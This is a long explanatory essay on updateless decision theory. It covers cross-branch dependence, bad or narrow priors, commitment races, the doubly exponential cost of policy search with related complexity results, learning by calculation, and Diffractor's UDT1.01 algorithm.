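In *Geometric UDT*, Demski gives an example where cross-branch dependence can make an observation worthless. The designers of a powerful AI know that humans ultimately value either rainbows or puppies, and consider each equally likely. The AI will find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Filling it with the one they don't value is worth nothing.

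We would usually expect each set of values to concern only the world in which humans hold it. Demski also considers "nosy neighbors", which are values that concern the other possible world just as much.

| Policy | Values concern their own world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
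| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the ordinary case, the best policy uses the observation, which raises the expected value from 50 to 95. With nosy values, the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the AI finds out. If humans turn out to value puppies, the AI will know this for certain and still fill their world with rainbows.

The result depends on how nosy the values are. If each set of values gives the other world a weight of k relative to its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50k, while following the evidence is still worth 95. The observation is therefore worth 45 − 50k until k reaches 0.9, and nothing after that. At k = 0.5, it is worth 20. Dependence between branches reduces the benefit of learning which world one is in, but only strong dependence removes it.

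A commenter defends the rainbow policy, judging it by the prior. If neither set of values depends on which world is actual, the commenter argues, the agent gains nothing by finding out, and rainbows are the better choice. Demski accepts this if the even odds really are the best description of what people want. But Demski judges the policy by people's true values, so if people have definite values that they haven't managed to put into words, and these turn out to concern puppies, the policy is an avoidable catastrophe for them.

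### Bad luck or a bad prior?

The same disagreement affects how we should judge the agent that gives up $998 in A. Suppose a lottery with 1,000 tickets decided which world the agent would live in, and only one ticket led to A. Then the agent in A was unlucky but had a good policy, since each of the other 999 tickets would have brought it a dollar. Suppose instead that 1/1,000 was a poor guess, made before the agent knew anything, and that there was never any real chance of B. Then the agent makes the same payment, but its policy was a mistake from the beginning.

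Examples like the mugging involve a lottery, but the critics are worried about an agent whose prior is a poor guess. In an imaginary dialogue in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a defender of updateless choice insists that an updateless agent departs from the best action in its own branch only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that "prior reason" isn't the same as "good reason". The defender answers that an agent has to trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. But people often trust beliefs that they can't yet describe. Alice can think that Bob's opinion of a restaurant is more accurate than hers without knowing what it is, and she can think the same about the opinion she will have next year.

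Building such doubts into the prior reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its figure of 1/1,000 is a bad guess, and that the right figure in that case is 1/2, its overall probability for A is just over 1/4. Its limit for c then falls from $999 to slightly under $3. This limit is much better but just as fixed, and the agent still pays up to that amount after it has proof of A.

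Demski calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost of UDT" in *Coherent Care*, a later essay that otherwise defends updateless choice. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present beliefs to recommend an action, whereas an updateless agent also needs a prior to evaluate its policies. This requirement is easy to meet for an agent that already comes with a prior, such as AIXI. It is harder for a person, who may have no good answer when asked what they believed before they knew anything.

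Soto's main example suggests that bad priors could be most harmful when agents deal with each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 10 for going straight while the other swerves, 0 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −20 for a crash. Under one driver's prior, the other has a 90% chance of swerving against someone who is certain never to swerve, and goes straight against anyone else. Never swerving is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, while a policy of swerving if the other driver keeps coming is worth 0.

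If both drivers have this prior, neither swerves and they crash, even though each can see the other coming. An updateful driver would swerve at the last moment and avoid the crash, but a driver who will never swerve can take advantage of the updateful driver's willingness to give way. Soto calls the general problem a "commitment race", because each side may want to commit before it learns, or even thinks, much about the other. In this example, never swerving is the better policy only if the other driver has more than a two-thirds chance of giving way, and a little more thought might have shown that the chance wasn't that high. Soto doesn't know how common such priors would be, and sees some reason to expect that most thinking about other agents is safe.

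Another commenter on Demski's essay argues more generally that an agent can't both be perfectly loyal to its prior and learn, because learning eventually requires it to stop taking counterfactual worlds into account. The commenter compares this with environments that contain irreversible traps. An agent that avoids every possible trap has to rely on its prior about where they are, and will never find out about some opportunities. Learning theorists often assume that there are no such traps. Demski suggests a similar assumption for updateless agents, that one branch can have only a limited effect on another, but admits that nothing in reality guarantees this.

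### What if the prior leaves out the true world?

The prior may also give the true world zero probability. An agent might find itself in a situation it had never imagined or had ruled out. Soto mentions an agent that comes across a radically new idea it hadn't considered when it set its prior.

When an observation has a prior probability of zero, neither updating on it nor deciding from the prior gives an agent any guidance by itself. All responses have the same expected utility under the prior, unless they affect other branches, and the probabilities conditional on the observation are undefined.

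A standard repair for updateful agents is to start with a *conditional probability system* instead of calculating conditional probabilities from a prior. The system specifies what to believe given any possible observation, including those with probability zero. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses such a system to model people with mistaken ideas about what causes what. When they see something that none of their theories can explain, the system gives them new beliefs, though they needn't have anticipated this change. An updateless agent could use such a system to choose among policies that are tied under its prior. It would then respond to an observation with prior probability zero as sensibly as the updateful agent does, provided that its response makes no difference anywhere else.

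If the response does make a difference elsewhere, the updateless agent is in serious trouble. Let p be the prior probability of A, and keep the predictor that pays $1 in B. The best policy gives up any amount below

(1 − p)/p dollars.

The most the agent would give up in A for one dollar in B is $1 at p = 1/2, $999 at p = 1/1,000, and $999,999 at p = one in a million. This limit grows without bound as p approaches zero. An agent that considers A impossible would give up everything it has there for even one cent in B. Tie-breaking doesn't help, because the policies are no longer tied. An updateful agent with a conditional probability system would start believing it is in A and keep its money.

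Often the prior leaves out the true world but still allows for everything the agent sees. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time. A conditionalizer will become almost certain of 60%, because that hypothesis fits the data better. An updateless agent will bet the same way if its bets don't affect other branches. *Unintended Consequences* describes a worse case, "perpetual delusion", in which an agent's own actions produce only evidence that fits its false beliefs perfectly. Neither conditionalizing nor being updateless protects an agent against this. A person may notice that none of their theories fits and think of a new one, but conditionalization alone doesn't include this step either.

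The third claim is therefore correct, but it is an objection to any agent that starts with too narrow a prior, updateless or not. It counts specifically against updateless agents only when their behaviour in the neglected world affects what they get elsewhere. The remedies also conflict, because a broader prior is less likely to leave out the true world but more likely to contain lizards.

### Committing from present knowledge

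In Wyeth's alternative, the agent still chooses policies, but it uses its current beliefs to do so. At any time, it may commit itself to the policy with the highest expected utility according to evidential reasoning from those beliefs. People on LessWrong call the result "Son of EDT", since it is whatever an evidential decision theorist would turn itself into. Wyeth compares it to the agent in Everitt, Leike and Hutter's work that treats its whole future policy as evidence.

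In the example with the two worlds, how much the agent would give up in A depends on when it commits. If it thinks of the predictor while A has a probability of 1/1,000, it commits to giving up any amount below $999, as an updateless agent would. If it first thinks of the predictor after evidence has raised the probability of A to 50%, it commits to giving up only amounts below $1. If it already has proof of A, it gives up nothing. Its counterpart in B then doesn't get the dollar, because the predictor there foresees that the agent would refuse.

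Wyeth expects this agent to do well in problems like Newcomb's if it anticipated them, and thinks that is all we can reasonably ask. In practice, it should act much less reasonably than an updateless agent only in a few cases around the time it is created. It wouldn't pay Omega in Nesov's version of the mugging, where the agent first hears of the game after the coin toss. Someone who thinks paying is right in that case will count this as a failure.

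Wyeth also concedes that an agent free to modify itself from the moment it exists may make its commitments when it still knows almost nothing, and so inherit the problem it was supposed to solve. Wyeth replies that it is unsafe to let any new agent modify itself unless someone can undo the damage and restart it. A mature agent might make only sensible changes, but its good behaviour would then depend on someone restraining it early on, or on a prior that makes early commitments look unattractive. Wyeth admits that such a prior might rescue updateless agents too.

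Another defect is that evidential decision theory doesn't endorse itself. An evidential agent would choose to become a different kind of agent, which might then change itself further. Wyeth grants that the agent could end up with a policy nobody can understand, though he suspects it wouldn't. He describes the scheme as "highly heuristic and ramshackle".

He is willing to accept this because he is asking what kind of agent to build. *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* separates that question from the questions of which act is best and which policy is best. He argues that an updateless policy can look attractive in the abstract, but the risk of a serious error is much easier to see when we imagine building a machine that follows it: "I just would not build a robot that way."

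A commitment still binds Wyeth's agent to the beliefs it held when it made the commitment. If it commits while A has a probability of 1/1,000, it will hand over $998 after seeing proof of A, just as the updateless agent does. But unlike the updateless agent, it doesn't have to treat every decision as if it had committed itself before it knew anything. How much this helps depends on how much the agent learns before it starts making commitments, and an agent worried about a commitment race has a reason to start early.

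## How hard is it to compute a policy for every possible history?

An agent that commits early also has to work out early which policy to commit to. In most of the examples so far, it had to compare at most four policies. With ten observations in a row, there would be too many policies for any computer to compare.

### Counting the policies

Diffractor's model in *UDT1.01* makes it easy to calculate how much computation a full policy requires. The game lasts n steps. At each step, the agent chooses from a finite set of acts and then receives one of a finite set of observations. A policy assigns an act to every history of fewer than n observations, and a utility function scores the complete histories. Since the chance of each observation can depend on the whole policy, the environment can contain Omega, or anything else that responds to what the agent would have done in other histories.

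If there are two possible observations at each step, the agent has one decision point before the first observation, two after it, four after the second, and so on. Ten steps give 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points. With two acts available at each, there are 2 to the power 1,023 policies, which is about 9 followed by 307 zeros.

Each extra step squares the number of policies and then doubles it. For a computer that evaluates a billion policies a second, the cost grows like this:

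| Steps | Decision points | Policies | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | about a ten-millionth of a second |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 292 years |
| 7 | 127 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ years |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 3 × 10²⁹¹ years |

Computer scientists call this growth *doubly exponential* because the number of policies is 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 1), and that exponent grows exponentially with n. A faster computer barely helps, since one a million times faster would finish the six-step game in under three hours but would still need 5 × 10¹⁵ years for the seven-step game.

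Even describing such an environment is just as hard. Since the chance of each observation may depend on the entire policy, a full description needs a probability for every combination of a decision point and a policy, which is 1,023 × 2¹⁰²³ numbers for ten steps. Diffractor points out that an updateless agent therefore uses a vast amount of data about its environment. Whoever stated the problem supplied all of it at the start, without explaining where it came from, so the agent didn't learn any of it along the way.

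### What updating saves

Now suppose there is no cross-branch dependence, and the chance of the next observation depends only on the observations so far and the agent's latest act. The agent can then use *backward induction*, which starts at the end of the game. At each of the last 512 decision points, it calculates the expected utility of both acts and records the better one and its value. It then works back one step at a time, calculating each act's value as the average of the values already recorded for the next step, weighted by the chance of each observation. The agent finds the best of the 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies with two evaluations at each of 1,023 decision points, or 2,046 in all.

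If the agent's earlier acts also matter, as when a doctor's first prescription affects the second test, the histories have to include acts as well as observations. There are then 349,525 decision points and about 700,000 evaluations, which is still trivial for a computer.

Backward induction relies on the agent being able to choose an action at one decision point without knowing what it would do in other branches. This fails in the counterfactual mugging, where what the agent would do after Heads determines whether it gets $1,000 after Tails. At the Heads decision point, backward induction compares −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing, so it selects refusing and assigns that point a value of $0. The comparison omits the $1,000 because that payoff is in another branch.

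An updateful agent doesn't have to work through the whole tree. After the first observation, it can ignore every history that began with a different observation, which leaves 511 decision points. After five observations, 31 are left.

An updateless agent can take the same shortcut only if it knows that its branches don't interact. If there might be a predictor somewhere, a branch the agent would like to ignore could contain the best reason for acting differently.

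This practical argument for updating doesn't depend on any view about what is rational. Someone who thinks a rational agent pays Omega could still build a machine that updates, because that machine will finish its calculations. Equally, the difficulty of finding the best policy doesn't show that some other policy is better.

### Why no clever method works in general

Diffractor argues that no algorithm can find the best policy in every environment without trying them all. For any policy, there is an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to every other agent. Finding that policy is like opening a combination lock with 1,023 switches that gives no sign of how many are right. An algorithm that tests policies one by one and skips even one will fail if the skipped policy is the one that gets the good outcome.

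An algorithm that could read the environment's description might find the combination there. But if the description is the full table of probabilities, reading it takes as long as trying the policies.

Diffractor thinks that earlier research on updateless decision theory stalled at this point. The explanation draws on learning theory, which studies when an algorithm can learn to do well in every environment of a given class. Some classes are too rich to learn. For example, if any yes-or-no property of ten-digit binary strings is possible, then seeing the answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 strings gives no information about the other 24. The class of all environments that respond to policies is even richer. Diffractor predicts that anyone who finds a well-behaved prior over such environments will turn out to have put most of the weight on a much smaller class.

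### What complexity theory has established

Complexity theorists have studied closely related problems, and their results show which features make planning hard. These theorists sort problems into classes. P contains the problems a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most theorists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

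In the standard model of planning under uncertainty, an environment moves between states, partly at random and partly in response to the agent's acts. The problem is to decide whether some policy achieves at least a given expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that this problem is P-complete if the agent always sees the current state, NP-complete if it never observes anything, and PSPACE-complete if its observations give it partial information.

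This is consistent with backward induction needing little computation, because complexity theorists measure computation against the length of the problem's description. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that the input consists of tables of probabilities and rewards, plus the number of steps, written as one mark per step. With ten hidden states, two acts and two observations, the tables hold about 250 numbers. Over fifty steps, the same problem has about 10¹⁵ histories of observations, and backward induction would have to visit them all.

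Some kinds of partial information are easier to plan with. Bovy and colleagues consider an agent that sees the true state with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise sees nothing. This problem is NP-complete, because the agent only has to keep track of the last state it saw, when it saw it, and the current time.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that, in the partially observed case, there is most likely no efficient way to *carry out* a best policy, even after unlimited calculation beforehand. To be efficient, the agent would have to choose each act quickly and use a reasonable amount of memory, which rules out storing a list of 10¹⁵ entries. So an updateless agent can't always avoid the difficulty by computing its policy once and storing the answer.

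The problem is still hard if the agent's policy can use only its latest observation and the time. Deciding whether a good enough policy of this kind exists is NP-complete. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a value within a fixed proportion of the best one.

None of these problems involves a predictor, so updateful agents face them too. If the only objection to updateless choice is that nobody could compute the best policy, the same objection applies to maximizing expected utility after updating. To count specifically against updateless choice, the objection has to be that dependence between branches makes the computation harder, and there is good evidence that it does.

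Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study teams whose members share a goal but make separate observations. Even with two members, planning for such a team is complete for NEXP, the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem exists, whether or not P equals NP.

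The proof uses a tiling puzzle. A very large square board has rules about which types of tile may be next to each other. Each team member is given the location of one square, chosen at random, and must name a tile for it. If the two squares are neighbours, the tiles must follow the rules. The members can be sure to avoid a penalty only if they have agreed on a tiling of the whole board.

The same puzzle works with one updateless agent and a predictor. The agent sees one square and names a tile, and the predictor works out which tile the agent would have named for another square. On a board with 1,024 squares on each side, twenty binary digits are enough to identify a square. The agent will only ever have to name one tile, but a perfect policy must fit together tiles for more than a million squares.

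### When one choice governs several situations

Games with imperfect recall, such as the absent-minded driver's, are hard for another reason. Their input is the entire game tree, not a short description of a huge number of histories. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that computes a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff in time polynomial in the size of the tree, provided the players remember everything. They also showed that if a player has imperfect recall, determining whether that player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard.

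The problem is hard even without an opponent. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Emanuel Tewolde, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Paul Goldberg show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single player has a strategy with an expected utility of at least t, judged before the game begins. This is true even if the game tree is only three moves deep and all the player's decision points look the same. It is also true if the player never passes two identical-looking decision points in one run, the tree is four moves deep, and there are two actions at each decision point.

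Approximate answers are also hard to compute. Tewolde and colleagues consider algorithms that get within εG of the best value, where G is the gap between the best and worst values and ε is any chosen fraction, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. No such algorithm exists for the first of these two kinds of game unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve without error in polynomial time on average.

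The problem is hard because a single entry in the strategy applies at several decision points, so their payoffs can't be maximized separately. The value of a strategy is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts. The driver's polynomial, 4p − 3p², has one variable and one peak, but a larger game can have many of both. A predictor that simulates the agent also makes a single entry apply at several decision points.

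### One act at a time

Dai's first algorithm, UDT1, avoids listing policies by ranking only the possible outputs for the input it has received. In the ten-step game it needs 20 evaluations, two at each of the ten decision points it reaches. It still ranks outputs by its prior, so it pays Omega. But each evaluation may be difficult, since it has to cover an output's effects in every branch.

In 2010 Dai found a game that this method can't reliably win. Omega tells you it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

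Suppose you are copy 1 and are considering A. You need to know what choosing A on input 1 implies about the other copy's choice on input 2. If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, and both options look worthless. If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, both options look equally good, so you might as well take A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also takes A, so you both get nothing.

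This game led Dai to the revised version, UDT1.1, which compares complete mappings:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

The last two mappings tie, and the algorithm takes whichever comes first on its list. Both copies run the same code with the same list, so they pick the same mapping. Copy 1 then looks up its entry and chooses A, while copy 2 chooses B. In McAllister's formal version, the only change to the "mathematical intuition" is that it now assigns probabilities given a whole mapping instead of given an input and an output.

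UDT1 can win this game if its designer gives it suitable intuitions. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 assumes that copy 1 will choose A, both choose correctly. But then the designer has already solved the game and written the solution into the algorithm. UDT1 has no general rule for producing such intuitions in a new game.

The problem can also arise without ties. Suppose a predictor checks what an agent would say after each of two observations, and pays $10 if both answers are B, $6 if both are A, and nothing if they differ. An agent that expects to answer A after the other observation does best to answer A after this one. It can settle on A in both cases and never earn the $10, even though each choice is best given the other. Diffractor compares the agent's versions in different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing but can still get stuck in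 an arrangement that none of them can improve alone. UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing for all of them at once, which brings back the doubly exponential search.

### Limiting how much the branches can interact

Diffractor's way forward is to restrict the environments. Let policies be random, and write π(h) for the probability of taking the second of two acts after history h. In a *locally affine* environment, the probability that the next observation after a history g is the second of two possible observations has the form

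c(g) + Σₕ m(g, h) · π(h),

where the sum runs over all the decision points. Each m(g, h) is a fixed number. Changing what the agent does at h therefore has the same effect on what follows g, whatever the rest of the policy is.

The *influence* of h on g is the absolute value of m(g, h), and an *influence measure* lists the influence of every decision point on a given g. If the influence is 0.03, switching from one act to the other at h changes the probability of the next observation after g by three percentage points.

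The counterfactual mugging fits this form. If Omega's predictions are right 90% of the time and the agent pays on Heads with probability π, it gets the prize on Tails with probability 0.1 + 0.8π. So the response to Heads has an influence of 0.8 on what happens after Tails.

The assumption makes environments much easier to describe. For ten steps with two acts and two observations, each of the 1,023 decision points needs one constant and 1,023 influences, or about a million numbers in total. The description now grows exponentially rather than doubly exponentially with the number of steps.

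Influence measures also make more precise the worry that an updateless agent will be stuck with foolish early commitments. In the earlier example with worlds A and B, the agent would give up almost $999 in A to get $1 in B, because its response in A completely determined what the predictor did in B. If that response changed the chance of payment by only 0.05 percentage points, the agent would give up at most about 50 cents. As a rough test, Diffractor compares the prior probability of reaching a decision point with that point's influence on the first observation. If the influence is larger, the agent will tend to decide based on how its choice affects the start of the game.

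The strict version of the assumption requires the formula to give a probability between 0 and 1 for every possible policy. The influences on any one observation then can't add up to more than 1, because otherwise the formula would give a number outside that range for some policy. This excludes the combination lock. For an agent with the right combination, changing any one of the 1,023 switches would turn certain success into certain failure, so the influences would add up to 1,023.

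The limit also restricts how often an agent will defer to the start of the game. Under Diffractor's test, the agent defers only at decision points whose prior probability is smaller than their influence on the first observation. Those influences sum to at most 1, so the prior probabilities of these points sum to less than 1, and the agent expects to defer less than once in the whole game.

This won't fully reassure critics of updatelessness, because the expectation is calculated from the prior. If a world has a prior probability of 1/1,000, an agent that finds itself there could defer hundreds of times without breaking the limit. Diffractor would like a stronger guarantee that in every endless history, the agent defers to any particular early moment in a smaller and smaller share of its decisions. Influence measures make this goal precise but don't ensure that an agent meets it.

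Nor does local affineness make it safe to optimize one act at a time. In Diffractor's "Surprise Game", an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. All the probabilities fit the formula, but the expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

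because the chance of fighting multiplies the chance of winning. The best p is 1/4, for an expected utility of 0.5625. Always fighting is worth 0. In longer games, the best act at one point can depend in the same way on what the agent does at another.

Diffractor therefore settles for a good policy that may not be the best. The agent starts from a guess about how it behaves in general, and checks whether taking some action slightly more often would raise its expected utility. In the Surprise Game, the agent should fight more if it expects to fight with probability below 1/4, and less if that probability is above 1/4. This method also extends to environments that aren't locally affine, since any smooth function is approximately affine near a given point. The algorithm that gives *UDT1.01* its name builds on this idea.

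A method that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck. Tewolde and colleagues give an example that comes down to an agent choosing twice between left, right and stopping, without remembering whether it has already chosen. It gets 5 for going left and then right, and nothing otherwise. If it goes left with probability l and right with probability r, its expected utility is 5 × l × r. An agent that always stops has l = r = 0, and increasing either one alone gains nothing, although l = r = ½ would give 1.25. Diffractor expects such traps to matter less when there are many decision points, because similar methods train large neural networks successfully, but nobody has proved this for policies.

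## What if working out the policy is itself a way of learning?

Even an agent that only improves its policy in small steps has to calculate what each step would gain, and it doesn't know the answer until it finishes. The answer then affects what it does, just as a dark sky or a positive test would. An agent with limited computing power therefore learns things while choosing a policy, and the policy doesn't specify how to respond to them.

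### Observations that come from thinking

For Diffractor, any data that affect an agent's actions count as observations. An observation is *plannable* if the policy specifies in advance how to react to it, and *unplanned* otherwise.

The doctor who treats only the patients who test positive makes both kinds of observation. The test result is plannable, because the policy has one entry for positive results and another for negative ones. To choose that policy, though, the doctor first had to calculate that treating positive patients is worth +0.36. If that value had been below zero, the doctor would have treated no one. The 0.36 is an unplanned observation, because it changed what happens to patients but the policy has no entry for it.

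Most of the numbers an agent needs are much harder to get. One of Diffractor's examples is how much an agent's decisions in wartime affect the probability of war in the first place.

The usual theory of probability doesn't allow for learning by thinking alone. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose output someone can't predict. If the output depends on a coin toss they didn't see, they need to look at the coin, but if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they could find out just by thinking. However, if one claim implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. A true claim about π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must already be certain of it.

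*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out that if the better of two options depends on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, Bayesian decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit, which doesn't help someone who is unable to calculate it.

A calculation may be very valuable to an agent that can do it. Suppose a bookmaker offers an even $10 bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even, and the agent has time to work it out. Before the calculation, either bet is worth $0 to the agent. Calculating the digit and betting on the answer is worth $10 because, as with the doctor's test, the agent can match its act to the result. But a policy that responds only to events in the outside world has to specify either "bet on odd" or "bet on even", because nothing the agent sees outside depends on the digit.

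### Why not plan for the calculations too?

The agent could add the results of its calculations to the policy's inputs, with entries such as "if the digit comes out odd, bet on odd". This works for one digit, but with more calculations the table soon becomes too large to manage. If the agent in the earlier ten-step game does one calculation before each act, and each calculation has ten possible results, the number of decision points rises from 1,023 to about 5.4 trillion.

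Choosing the entries of the larger table also takes new calculations. Say a doctor makes a quick estimate of a treatment's benefit and considers the rule "treat if the estimate is above zero". Whether this is a good rule depends on how often such estimates are wrong, and in which direction. Finding out takes another calculation, and the table has no entry for its result. The doctor could add one, but would then need to know how far to trust the second calculation. However large the table gets, the agent has to choose its entries using some result that the table doesn't cover.

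An agent could instead think for a while, freeze its beliefs and use them to plan everything. But it would still have reacted, without a plan, to whatever it worked out before the freeze.

### Where the idealized agent gets its information

In Diffractor's view, the idealized updateless agent still depends on learning, because someone has already put the results of learning into its prior. In the counterfactual mugging, for example, the story specifies the fair coin, the size of the prize and Omega's reliability, which anyone who really met Omega would have to find out.

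Diffractor proposes using the standard of learning theory instead, which is to look for a single algorithm that approaches the best possible behaviour in *every* environment in a class that the designer chooses. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room that pays $1 a day and the other to a room that pays nothing, and the class consists of the two possible arrangements. If the agent can change rooms, it can learn this class, because it loses at most one day's pay by trying the wrong door. If the doors lock behind it, no algorithm can learn the class, because whichever door the agent tries, it gets nothing forever in one of the two arrangements.

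This standard is closer to the Bayesian one than it looks. An algorithm that does well in every environment also does well on average under any prior over them. Conversely, suppose an algorithm's average reward per day falls short of the best possible by 0.0001, averaged over a prior. It can't beat the best possible in any environment, so its shortfall in an environment with a prior probability of 1/1,000 is at most 0.1. Under either standard, the designer has to choose a smaller class of environments, because no agent can learn the class of all environments that react to policies.

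Within a suitable class, an agent can learn to pay Omega. Suppose it plays the mugging every day with a new coin, and it knows only that Omega's accuracy never changes. For the first few hundred days, it plans to pay on odd dates and refuse on even ones. Whenever the coin lands Tails, it checks whether the prize matches its plan for that day. If Omega is right more than 55% of the time, the agent pays on Heads from then on. It has updated its beliefs about Omega, but it still ranks policies as if it didn't know how each day's coin landed.

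Many standard learning algorithms can't learn to pay Omega. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study algorithms that learn a value for each act and choose by those values, in environments that respond to the agent's policy. They prove that such an algorithm can settle on a policy only if each act in the policy is the best one, given that the agent has that policy. A policy of paying Omega doesn't meet this condition, because refusing is always the better act once the coin has landed Heads. To learn to pay, the agent has to compare the results of whole policies.

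### Isn't that updating?

An obvious objection is that an agent has updated if it first finds out what kind of environment it is in. Diffractor replies that this objection arises only because people have been vague about what the prior contains. An updateless agent that pays a reliable Omega and refuses an unreliable one needs to know which it is facing, so either the agent found out or whoever wrote its prior did.

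This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a purer updateless agent is possible, since nobody could build an agent that chose good policies without using information from somewhere. But it leaves open which facts an agent should learn and which it should treat as one branch among several.

In Demski's weekly mugging, a single coin toss governs every game. If the toss is an event inside one environment, the best policy is to pay. But a designer could instead put two environments in the class, one where the coin landed Heads and one where it landed Tails. In the Heads environment the best policy is never to pay, while in the Tails environment it is to be an agent that *would* pay on Heads. No policy does well in both, so an agent can't learn this class. The learning-theory standard gives no reason to prefer one description to the other, so the designer's choice of class in effect decides what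 the agent will update on.

### How UDT1.01 works

UDT1.01 is Diffractor's attempt at an algorithm that uses unplanned observations without giving up the benefits of commitment. It is meant to ensure that an agent never does worse by thinking than it would have by committing to an act in advance and ignoring its later calculations.

At each point, the algorithm takes as input the history of observations from the outside world, which is plannable, and what Diffractor calls the agent's *epistemic state*, which is unplanned. The epistemic state contains the agent's current estimates of expected utilities, its guesses about its own policy, and its opinions about how its acts at one point affect what it observes at another. In the earlier model, the agent knew from the start how the environment responds to each policy, but here it has only opinions, which may change as it thinks.

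For each available act, the agent estimates how its expected utility would change if it took that act slightly more often at this point. It then takes the act with the highest estimate. The estimate adds up four terms, and they don't all use the same beliefs:

| Term | What it covers | Whose beliefs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects on what happens next, such as losing $100 to Omega | The agent's present self |
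| Retrocausal | Effects on what has already happened, such as the driver's decision to rescue the hitchhiker | The past self whose prospects depended on the act |
| Cross-branch | Effects in other branches, such as Omega's prize on Tails | The latest self that didn't yet know which branch was actual |
| Correction | Mistakes that a past self expected the present self to make | That past self |

("Retrocausal" doesn't imply that causes work backwards. The driver simply responds to a forecast.)

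The rule is to use the most recent self that could still have made a useful commitment. Later selves know more, but the agent can't use one that has already seen the outcome the commitment was supposed to influence. For example, once the traveller is in the city, they would disregard the rescue because it is already settled. A much earlier self would leave the decision to a better-informed self. Diffractor also considers asking the version of the agent in the other branch, but that version can't bind this one, and there may be no fact about what it believes, particularly if the branches differ over a digit of π.

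The correction is needed because committing to a choice now sometimes has an effect that making the same choice later wouldn't. An opponent might see a promise the agent makes today but be unable to predict what it will decide tomorrow. Without the correction, the agent would ignore the promise's effect when it decides tomorrow.

In the counterfactual mugging with an Omega that is right 90% of the time, the causal term for paying is ½ × (−$100) = −$50. Paying raises the chance of the prize on Tails by 80 percentage points, so the cross-branch term is ½ × 0.8 × $1,000 = +$400. With no other effects, the total is +$350 and the agent pays. Suppose that after hearing Heads, the agent works out that it urgently needs the money and that handing it over would do as much harm as losing $900. The causal term is now −$450, which brings the total to −$50, so the agent refuses. The agent weighs its past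 self's wishes by how much was at stake in them, so a large enough surprise can outweigh them. Diffractor regards this flexibility as an advantage.

When the agent should randomize, it uses predictions about its own actions instead of a coin toss. In the Surprise Game, the best policy is to fight the monster a quarter of the time. The agent fights whenever it thinks its probability of fighting is below a quarter, and otherwise takes the safe reward. If its predictions about itself are accurate over many games, they must stay close to a quarter, and it fights about that often.

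### Leaving out the details of other branches

The past selves in this scheme have to form opinions about a huge number of later situations. Diffractor reduces their work with an idea from Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has developed a theory of choice for agents that consider a set of possible environments and plan for the worst of them. When Kosoy's agent observes h, it keeps two extra numbers for each environment in the set. One is λ, the probability of reaching h at all. The other is b, the expected utility contributed by the branches where h doesn't happen. It then values an act at

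λ · E(u | h, act) + b

in the environment where this is lowest.

Ellsberg's urn shows the effect. The agent planned to bet on black, with yellow also winning, and now hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn has k black balls, then λ is (30 + k)/90, black wins with probability k/(30 + k), and b is (60 − k)/90. Betting on black is therefore worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is 2/3 for every k. Switching to red would be worth (90 − k)/90, which falls to 1/3 when k is 60, so the agent keeps to its plan. It has updated each environment on "not yellow", but b still includes the payoff from yellow, a hedge that an ordinary updating agent would ignore.

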